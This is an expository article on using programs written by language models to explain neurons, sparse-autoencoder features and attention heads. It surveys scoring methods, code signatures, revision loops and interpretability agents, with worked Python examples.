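# Executable code explanations of neural network components

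## Network units, activations and explanations in prose

An executable explanation is a hypothesis about one part of a neural network, written as a short program. Given the same text as the network, the program predicts how strongly that part will respond. Anyone can run it on text its writer never saw and compare the predictions with the real values. A language model usually writes the program. The idea grew out of an earlier practice in which the language model writes an English sentence instead, and it uses the same vocabulary and much of the same scoring method.

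### Tokens, layers and units

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer may keep "running" whole and split "escaping" into "esc" and "aping". Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) sketches the transformer layout for the GPT family. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

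A neuron is one element of an MLP. For every token it produces one number, its activation. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Suppose the model processes "He kept running past the building", and suppose each word is one token. The record of an invented neuron might look like this:

| Token | He | kept | running | past | the | building |
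|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real records are messier, with small values scattered over irrelevant tokens, but they have this shape.

Many neurons are hard to explain because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to get around this problem. Its encoder turns an internal vector of the language model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each place in the list is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. A feature's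 record, like a neuron's, has one number per token.

Attention heads are different. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head sets how much every token position draws on every other. The head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, compares queries with keys, and converts the results into weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write the outcome as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K stack the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and softmax makes each row of weights add up to one. For the first four tokens of the sentence above, an invented head might produce this grid:

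| | He | kept | running | past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **kept** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **running** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **past** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Each row represents a token that receives information, and each column represents a token that supplies it. This head puts most of its weight on the preceding token. The upper right contains zeros because in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, no token can receive information from a later one. BERT, an older model, processes text in both directions, so its weights fill the whole grid. For a text of n tokens, an explanation of a head has to predict an n-by-n grid, while an explanation of a neuron has to predict only n numbers.

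"Unit" will cover all of these: neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and attention heads.

### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps.

The first step is to explain each neuron. The team ran GPT-2 XL over a large body of text and picked out the excerpts that activated each neuron most. Lee and colleagues report that the team used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the top five, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The prompt lists each token next to its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4, as the explainer, answers with a short phrase about what the neuron responds to.

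In the next step, a simulator (also GPT-4) receives the phrase and a new piece of text, but has no access to the neuron or its activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the probability-weighted average of those numbers is the predicted activation.

The third step compares the two sets of numbers by their Pearson correlation. With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones and bars for averages, the score is

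r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The score ignores scale, so a simulator that always predicts half the true value still scores 1.

The choice of test text affects the result. Most neurons are inactive on most tokens, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, on a mixture of strongly activating excerpts and random ones. They also used a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside the running model and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift, relative to the shift when the neuron's average activation is used instead. That test takes too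 much compute to run widely, and the correlation became the usual score.

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and describes most of these as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models (the models under study). In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147.

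The low scores were partly due to the choice of units. When the team searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, instead of using individual neurons, the average rose to 0.718. The search optimized the score it reported, so this figure overstates how well directions can be explained, but the gap is large and fits the view that neurons are the wrong units to explain. The prompting was also partly responsible. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but did not change with GPT-4.

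### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute for a dictionary of 100,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues argued that it also tests the wrong thing. A typical feature is active in a tiny fraction of contexts. An explanation should mainly distinguish those contexts from the rest, but simulation as people usually run it concentrates on the active ones. Their replacements for simulation use yes-or-no questions.

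In detection, a scorer model receives the explanation and five shuffled excerpts and predicts whether each excerpt activates the feature, answering 1 or 0. It doesn't have to identify where in the excerpt the feature activates. In fuzzing, the excerpts come with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. According to the *eleuther_fuzz* entry on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and their explanations, the method creates wrong examples by marking random tokens in the same proportion as in real ones.

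| Method | Question for the model | Cost per 100,000 features | Median score | Score of a random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Detection | Is the feature active in this excerpt? | $588 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing | Are these the right tokens? | $676 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

These are Paulo and colleagues' figures with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, as the scorer. Chance performance is about one half for detection and fuzzing and zero for simulation, so the scores are not comparable across methods. The price of simulation depends on whether the model predicts all tokens in one pass or one at a time. The cheaper methods lost little validity. On 81 explanations that people had also rated, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

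All three are in use in 2025 and 2026, with some variations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correlation score but trains a dedicated simulator for it, and fine-tunes explainers to describe a feature directly from its vector. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* offers the original OpenAI explainer with newer models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses detection. Two open models each write descriptions and test the other's, partly on hard negatives, which are excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a judge model only four active and four inactive contexts per feature, so the score is rough for any one feature but usable when averaged over a thousand.

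*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant of fuzzing in which the scorer sorts documents into bands by how active the feature is. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes the descriptions and checks them. This is convenient, but a model may well be lenient when checking its own wording. Bills and colleagues had a similar concern, that explanations might work for the simulator but mean little to a person, and they checked that people preferred the high-scoring ones.

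Even a high average score should be compared with a baseline. Paulo and colleagues found that features from a randomly initialized autoencoder scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. But the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites later work in which autoencoders on randomized language models got aggregate scores similar to those of autoencoders on trained models in several settings.

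### The simulator's share of the score

All of these methods use a language model to predict activations from the explanation, because a sentence alone doesn't specify the activation for a given token. The score therefore measures the explanation and the model together.

The same explanation can score differently for the same neuron and sentence, depending on the simulator. For example, Neuronpedia shows the label "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'" for a feature of GPT-2 small. If this label were the explanation of the invented neuron above, which was active only on "running", a simulator that predicted 9 for "running" and 0 for the rest would give it a score of 1.00. A less careful simulator that also predicted 9 for "building" would give it 0.63. A third might treat "kept running" as past tense and predict 0 everywhere, leaving the correlation undefined.

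Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to recognize marked links as links, while simulation required it to work out which part of the link would be active, which the explanation does not specify. The low score alone does not show whether the explanation is bad or the test is unfair. The same uncertainty arises when a change of simulator shifts the median score of one set of explanations from 0.26 to 0.33. A high score is also ambiguous, since a capable simulator can use its own knowledge of language to fill in what a vague explanation omits.

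In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations. They considered whether a restricted, more precise English would help, but objected that people would need training to read it. In a passage that Atkinson and Feucht quote, they suggest that it may then be better to choose an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language. Hayes and colleagues also start from the complaint that natural language descriptions can be ambiguous or hard to formalize.

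So here is one hypothesis in both forms. As a sentence:

> The neuron responds to present tense verbs ending in "ing".

And as a Python function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a list of predicted activations:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    hit = lambda t: t.strip().lower().endswith("ing")
    return [10 if hit(t) else 0 for t in tokens]
```

For the six tokens in the example, the function returns 10 for "running" and "building" and 0 for the others, which gives a score of 0.63 on every run. No part of the code corresponds to the word "verbs". The second line tests only the spelling, so "king" and "ceiling" will also get a 10.

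## What a program must state about a unit

The `predict` function above takes a list of tokens and returns one number for each. That is its signature: what the function accepts, and the form of what it returns. Anyone who tests explanations in bulk has to fix the signature in advance, because one script calls every program in the same way. Hayes and colleagues give their explainer this signature when the unit is a head of GPT-2:

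```python
predict_attention_map(sentence: str) -> tuple[list[str], np.ndarray]
```

The program takes a sentence as raw text and returns its tokens and a grid of attention weights. Each row must sum to 1 and no token may attend to a later one, as in the attention head.

An English explanation can leave some cases undefined. For example, "attends to the previous token" doesn't specify what happens at the first token, which has no predecessor. A program has to output a number for that token.

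### Four kinds of program

A yes-or-no classifier decides for each token whether the unit is active. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. In code:

```python
def is_active(tokens):
    return [i > 0 and "," in tokens[i - 1] for i in range(len(tokens))]
```

A graded scoring function also predicts how strong the response is. Gurnee and colleagues found "alphabet neurons", which respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. A program for a "k" neuron therefore needs three levels (the values 10 and 4 are invented):

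```python
def activation(tokens):
    def score(token):
        t = token.strip().lower()
        if t == "k":
            return 10
        return 4 if t.startswith("k") else 0
    return [score(t) for t in tokens]
```

For an attention head, the program returns a grid. This one describes a head that looks one token back:

```python
def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    grid = np.zeros((n, n))
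    grid[0, 0] = 1          # the first token can only draw on itself
    for i in range(1, n):
        grid[i, i - 1] = 1
    return grid
```

The most general signature has no tokens in it at all, only a number or a string going in and some output coming back. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, a benchmark of hidden functions that stand in for parts of a network, include a string function that turns "apple" into "flppa". It moves the last letter one place along the alphabet and reverses the result:

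```python
def f(s):
    shifted = s[:-1] + chr(ord(s[-1]) + 1)
    return shifted[::-1]
```

The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and absolute values. Some return noise over part of their input range, so a full explanation needs an `if` as well as a formula.

### Tokens, order, thresholds and libraries

Each signature requires seemingly minor choices that are claims about the unit, such as how to handle tokenization. A common word like "on" often has four tokenizations, capitalized or lowercase and with or without a leading space. The `strip().lower()` in the "k" program treats all such variants alike, which may be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicate neurons for the same string that differed in whether they responded to it as a whole word, at the start of a word or in the middle of one.

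Parsers may divide text differently from the model. spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, labels words, while GPT-2 works on tokens, so Hayes and colleagues supply helper functions that map one to the other. *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, does without them. Its program for grammatical links uses spaCy's word number plus one as the token number, so if the tokenizer splits a word such as "escaping" in two, every later link is in the wrong place.

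The next choice is whether the program may use later tokens. A program that receives the whole list of tokens can read them, but a unit in a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 cannot. Two of the *ViewLLM* programs are designed to use later tokens, one to predict attention to the next token and the other to predict attention to upcoming punctuation. They could fit a head in BERT but not one in GPT-2.

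With neurons the error is harder to notice, because a program that reads later tokens may still score well. Gurnee and colleagues found late-layer neurons that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and that are active far more often when the next token is in that set. The neuron has no access to that token. It responds to earlier text that makes a year likely, so a program that checks whether the next token is a year would predict the activations fairly well but misdescribe their cause. Using a parser can introduce the same error, since parsers usually read the whole sentence before labeling a word. Running the program separately on each prefix of the text and keeping only the last value prevents the error, but requires one run per token.

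A classifier also needs a threshold above which the unit counts as active. The alphabet neuron detects the lone letter "k" at a high threshold and words that begin with "k" at a low one, and a program for either is right at its own threshold. A graded function doesn't need a threshold, but it has to get the spacing of its levels right. The overall scale doesn't affect the correlation score, but levels of 0, 9 and 10 would be a different hypothesis from 0, 4 and 10. For an attention head, the requirement that rows sum to 1 fixes the scale.

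Finally, the permitted libraries determine what a program can express briefly. A regular expression, which matches patterns of characters, would make the same mistake about "building" as `predict` did. With spaCy, the one-line test `w.tag_ == "VBG"` (the tag for "-ing" forms of verbs) picks out only the verbs, provided spaCy tags the sentence correctly. The tagger is itself a trained model, so part of the explanation then depends on something nobody has written out as rules. Hayes and colleagues allow spaCy, NLTK (another language library, which includes word lists) and NumPy for arithmetic.

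### Logical formulas over a fixed list of concepts

Researchers were writing exact hypotheses about neurons before language models could write code. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, treat each concept as a function that returns 1 or 0 for an input, and join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They score a formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. For the invented neuron active only on "running", the rule "ends in ing" has an IoU of 0.5, because it is also true of "building".

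The main experiment covered the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network that classifies scenes. The concepts were 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colors, marked on the images pixel by pixel. A unit counted as active where its value was in its top 0.5%. The search started from single concepts. At each step, it extended the ten best formulas by one concept, then kept the ten best.

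The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per formula to 0.099 with up to ten. For example, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and stadiums but excluded football fields reached 0.17. In a manual inspection of 128 units, 69% were judged to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and the rest to respond to at least some unrelated ones.

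These scores are low even after the improvement, partly because the list of concepts was limited. One unit detects vertical rails, which the annotations don't label, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The search may also have missed better formulas, because it proceeds step by step and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that a complete search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The threshold also meant that formulas were fitted only to the highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that this leaves the rest of the range unexplained, and extends the search to several ranges of activation.

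Mu and Andreas also studied 1,024 neurons in a network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the first entails or contradicts the second. They counted a neuron as active when its value was above zero. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and spaCy's part-of-speech tags, each in either the premise or the hypothesis, plus four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, expanded a word to the five nearest words in a table of word vectors, so a formula could cover a group of similar words.

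Many of the neurons followed crude rules. One favored "contradiction" mainly when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be on inputs where that neuron was active (r = −0.60), as one would expect if the formulas were picking up shortcuts. But a high IoU did not always mean a clear explanation. The formula for unit 473 scored 0.586, far above the 0.12 to 0.24 of the other examples, yet Mu and Andreas labeled the unit "unclear". The formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis contains none of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most sentence pairs must meet that condition, so the formula probably scored high because the neuron is active most of the time.

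### Several hundred tests for GPT-2 neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied hand-built hypotheses to language models on a larger scale, without training an explainer. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, on 100 million tokens, and looked for neurons with a close counterpart in the other models. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had one. After inspecting many of these neurons by hand, they wrote several hundred automated tests. Some check a property of the token, such as whether it is all capitals or contains a digit. Others use spaCy's labels for part of speech, grammatical role and word form.

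Each test labels every token 1 or 0. Its score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activations that the label removes:

1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)

Here v stands for the activations, y for the label, β for the fraction of tokens with label 1, and σ² for variance. The score needs no threshold on the activations, because only the label is binary. For the invented neuron and the "ing" rule, the score is 0.4, the square of the 0.63 correlation found earlier. The score always equals the squared correlation when the label is binary.

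The most common family was neurons for one particular word or word piece, mostly in the first two layers. The team also found alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. The comma neuron led the team to rerun the single-word tests with every label shifted by one token. This revealed many more neurons that the earlier tests had missed. These neurons depend on the previous token and are most often in layers 4 to 6.

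The same tests work on a neuron's output. The program labels the tokens in the vocabulary instead of the tokens in a text, and the target is how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's probability. One neuron raised the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, a rule that fits in a single line of code.

The team found many neurons for topics and concepts, including some for places in Canada or Japan, but had no good way of generating the labels. They fell back on the source of each document and on topics labeled by hand, and acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorized.

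### Rules from formal languages

Nobody knows in advance which rules a network needs for ordinary text, so in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages with known grammars: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' internal states, examined the features by hand, and correlated each feature's activations with a stated rule.

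The arithmetic language puts operators before their operands. A counter of how many expressions are still missing starts at 1, and each token adds its number of operands minus one. One feature was active when the counter stood at exactly 1. As a program:

```python
def one_more_needed(tokens):
    needed, out = 1, []
    for t in tokens:
        needed += operands(t) - 1   # 0 for a digit, 1 to 3 for an operator
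        out.append(needed == 1)
    return out
```

The correlation between this rule and the feature was 0.972. For the other features in the team's list, it ranged from 0.814 (no open brackets of one type) to 0.999 (adverbs). The list contains features the team had managed to identify, so these figures don't show how well a typical feature fits a rule.

A function from text to activations can describe very accurately when a unit is active without showing whether the model uses it. Menon and colleagues held the counter feature at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. If the model used the feature to keep count, it should have stopped too early or run on. In every example they list, the model produced exactly the number of expressions required. Holding the adjective feature fixed had no visible effect either. When they added a term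 encouraging causal effects to the autoencoder's training, changing the features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did alter the output as predicted, though large changes also made many of the sentences ungrammatical.

### From choosing a hypothesis to writing one

In all of these studies, a person had to decide in advance what an explanation could contain. Mu and Andreas left out spatial relations such as "above" and "below", so no formula could include them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) loosens this restriction by making the list of concepts easier to extend. A model marks the concepts in the images instead of human annotators, and the user can add or remove concepts after seeing the results.

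A language model that writes code does not need a list, because it can make up a condition for one unit, choose the constants, look back three tokens or keep a counter, all within the same function signature. The comma rule and the expression counter each take a few lines of Python, but neither can be built from AND, OR and NOT over properties of the current token. Hayes and colleagues present their work as a move from compact Boolean or integer expressions to this richer space of programs.

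The drawback is that nobody can search the space of possible programs completely. A list of 1,105 concepts and a maximum length define a finite set of formulas, but the programs a language model proposes depend on what it has learned and on its prompt. Menon and colleagues avoided language-model explainers because such models might not know the grammars used in the study. In their prompt, Hayes and colleagues suggest looking for positional patterns, syntactic patterns and mixtures of the two.

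## How a language model writes and revises the program

Nobody can search all possible programs, so the explainer works by trial and error. It writes a few programs, a script runs them against recorded activations, and the explainer sees the mistakes and tries again. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) and *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) developed this loop on puzzles, giving GPT-4 a few inputs and outputs of a hidden rule and asking for the rule. Explaining a unit is much the same problem, with text as the input and activations as the output.

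### The loop

For a unit, the complete loop has eight steps. Published versions leave some of them out.

1. Record the unit's activations on a body of text, and divide the texts into working examples, a validation set and a test set.
2. Show the explainer some working examples: texts where the unit is strongly active, texts where it is weakly active, and near misses, which look like the active texts but leave the unit silent.
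3. Ask for several candidate programs with the agreed signature.
4. Run each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. Discard programs that crash, run too long or return output of the wrong shape.
5. Score the remaining programs on the working examples.
6. Return the best program to the explainer with its worst errors, giving the text, the real activations and the predicted ones. Ask for a revision and go back to step 4, up to a fixed number of rounds.
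7. Score all the surviving versions on the validation set and keep the best one.
8. Run that program on the test set and report the result.

Take the `predict` function from earlier, which returns 10 for any token ending in "ing". Its error report would list "building", with a real activation of 0 and a prediction of 10. One possible revision replaces the spelling test with spaCy's tag for "-ing" verbs. Another keeps the spelling test and adds an exception:

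```python
def predict(tokens):
    def hit(token):
        t = token.strip().lower()
        return t.endswith("ing") and t != "building"
    return [10 if hit(t) else 0 for t in tokens]
```

Both revisions score 1.00 on the original sentence. Only new text, with words such as "ceiling" in it, can separate them.

The published loops differ mainly in step 6. Qiu and colleagues revise only the best candidate and list all the examples it got wrong. Wang and colleagues revise every candidate, each time adding the first error message or wrong answer to the prompt. Hayes and colleagues show the explainer the best and worst cases and revise once.

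### Which examples to show

The texts with the strongest activations are unrepresentative, although they are a natural place to start because they tend to look clean and suggest a pattern. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations look much noisier and make up more than 98% of the total for the sparse-autoencoder features they studied. An explainer given only the top examples of the "k" neuron would write a program for the lone letter and miss the words that begin with it.

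Examples that strongly activate a unit also don't show where a rule stops applying. One feature in the LessWrong study responds to recorded evidence, and a program that looked for the word "video" might fit its top examples well. Sentences about music videos showed that the word alone was not the pattern. Random texts on which the feature is inactive would not have helped much, because almost any narrow rule predicts no activity on them. A good way to find near misses is to run the draft program on a large body of text and collect the places where it predicts activity but the unit has none.

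### Several candidates, and real execution

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of extra candidates and extra rounds. In List Functions, one of their datasets, each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. GPT-4 stated each rule in English and then translated it into Python. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which the program got every unseen example right.

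| | One candidate per round | Five candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Up to three rounds | 52.8 | 61.2 |

More candidates and more rounds each helped by about the same amount, and the gains added up. When GPT-4 predicted the outputs directly, without stating a rule, it solved 39.6% of the puzzles.

Wang and colleagues used a harder test, 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English for each puzzle and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs per hypothesis and had three rounds to correct them.

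| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the grid directly | 17 |
| 64 programs, no English hypotheses | 23 |
| English hypotheses condensed by GPT-4, then programs | 30 |
| A person picks the correct GPT-4 hypothesis, then programs | 33 |
| A person writes the hypothesis, then programs | 45 |

Writing hypotheses in English first helped less here than it appears to in the table. Before any revision, programs written from the condensed hypotheses solved 24 puzzles, one more than programs written directly, so most of the gain to 30 came from the feedback rounds. On List Functions the English step looks more useful, with 69% of tasks solved, compared with 59% for the same number of programs written directly.

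GPT-4 proposed a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles, and it turned 33 of those into a working program. The wording of a hypothesis also affected whether GPT-4 implemented it correctly. For one puzzle, GPT-4 wrote an incorrect program when a person had described part of the puzzle as a "color pattern", but a correct one from its own phrase, "3x3 colored square".

Running the code is essential because an explainer's own assessment that its program fits the examples is poor evidence that it does. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules instead of running them through an interpreter, the share of puzzles solved in MiniSCAN, a small made-up command language, fell from over 80% to almost zero.

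Discarding programs that crash still leaves those that run but give wrong results. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests six recent models on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. On a first attempt without an example, about 73% of their programs compiled but only 53% to 55% were correct, so about a fifth ran and computed the wrong thing. Adding one input–output example raised the share of correct programs by six or seven percentage points. In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) gave eleven models a mathematical description, at most five examples and one attempt at writing a Python function. Dan found that the models could often write plausible code but were unreliable at working out an exact rule. Neither test included revision, so both results describe the programs that a revision loop would start from.

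### When revision fits the examples and nothing else

The extreme case is a program with the answers stored inside it:

```python
SEEN = {"He kept running past the building": [0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0]}

def predict(tokens):
    return SEEN.get("".join(tokens), [0] * len(tokens))
```

A program that hard-codes the activations in the working example fits that example perfectly but predicts no activation everywhere else. This is easy to spot by reading the code, and testing the program on any new text that activates the component will reveal it. A long list of exceptions also memorizes the example, but is harder to notice.

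Qiu and colleagues saw that GPT-4 tended to patch a rule to fit one failed example instead of starting again. In one case, it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". These patches could not fix a rule if the idea behind it was wrong. Asking for new candidates as well as revisions in each round partly solves this problem.

Generating more candidates per round can make the result worse. On MiniSCAN, three rounds solved 95% of the puzzles with one candidate per round, but 85% with five. The loop ranked candidates only by how well they fitted the examples already seen, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that this favored rules that generalized less well.

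Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a program that passed all the training examples almost always passed the test as well, with one exception on ARC. But an ARC program has to reproduce whole grids exactly, which a wrong rule will rarely do by luck. Activations are noisy and graded, so a short program is unlikely to match them exactly. Without a perfect score to stop at, the loop has to choose among imperfect programs by small differences. Wang and colleagues warn that other tasks may need extra protection against false positives, and that some need a measure other than an exact match.

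Noise is a problem for the explainer too. Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight examples in each List Functions puzzle, and GPT-4 did substantially worse. Telling it that some examples might be wrong recovered only part of the loss. People also did worse, but their relative drop was smaller. For a unit, the worst errors in step 6 will often be odd activations that no sensible rule would predict, so it makes sense to tell the explainer that it can leave some errors unexplained.

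Choosing the program with the highest score inflates that score, even if no program is written to game it. Suppose 64 programs each have a true average score of 0.50, and their scores on a small sample vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 64 will score about 0.62 on that sample. The validation set in step 7 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is also used for selection. Only the test set, which plays no part in any choice, gives an unbiased score.

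Most of the benefit of revision comes from the first round. With hypotheses written by people, Wang and colleagues solved 38 ARC puzzles before any feedback, 44 after one round, 45 after two, and still 45 after three. Each round also adds to the cost, which in 2023 could reach $1.50 for testing one hypothesis with eight programs and two rounds of feedback.

Newer systems use the same loop with more computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition built on ARC, describes programs that evolve over many cycles of proposal and checking until they give the right answer on every training pair. One entrant, Berman, evolved instructions in English, and another, Pang, evolved Python programs while building a library of reusable functions. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that SOAR, a self-improving system, solved 52% of ARC's public test set. *The ARC of Progress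 towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining programs from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 reached 72.9% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, the successor benchmark. These results can't be compared directly with those from 2023 because the problem sets differ, but they show that the loop is still useful with much stronger models, at least where the examples are free of noise.

### Code that explains and code that experiments

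Several systems that write code about neurons do not produce executable explanations. Their code runs experiments:

```python
images = tools.text2image(["a dog in a bow tie", "a child in a bow tie", "a dog"])
activations, masks = system.call_neuron(images)
```

These lines measure a neuron's response to three generated images. They predict nothing and, unlike an executable explanation, they cannot run without the network.

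The example follows the interface of MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA. Schwettmann and colleagues had earlier let an agent query the hidden functions in FIND, and MAIA extended the idea to vision models. It can fetch the 15 real images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones (for example, by adding antelope horns to a horse), and ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe what it sees. After a series of experiments, it returns a description and a short label in English.

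The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. GPT-4 turned each description of a neuron into prompts for images that should or should not activate it, and the team measured the neuron's actual response to them. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that uses only the images that activate a neuron most, and often did as well as those of human experts with the same tools. The team also built 85 artificial neurons with known rules. Judges who compared descriptions with the true rule preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time.

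MAIA did worse without the real images that activated a component most strongly, and also without generated images, which supports combining strong examples with deliberate tests. It still needed supervision, because Rott Shaham and colleagues found that it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from very few images. An agent can also get the right answer by recalling a published analysis, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that tests based on replicating earlier analyses may conceal this.

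Later versions give the agent more freedom in how it writes code but produce the same kind of output. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the agent write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse earlier results. *AnyBottle* (2026) prompts MAIA to conclude after 25 rounds, again with a description and a label.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the experimental approach to sparse-autoencoder features in language models. It starts from ten strongly activating texts and has GPT-5 propose four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system runs it through the language model being studied and records the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. The accepted hypotheses go into a final description,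 which may have several parts if the feature responds to several things.

One feature in the Qwen3-4B model shows the benefit of testing a description. Neuronpedia labeled the feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". It then added that activations were moderate, with "occasional spillover", a phrase that a program would have to define precisely.

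Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia in three models, using four layers per model and ten features per layer. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the explanation that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded value. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia to 0.59 with SAGE. Predictive accuracy, the simulator correlation on held-out text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain in generative accuracy is unsurprising because SAGE's loop consists of writing sentences to activate the feature, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures.

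### An agent against a fixed pipeline

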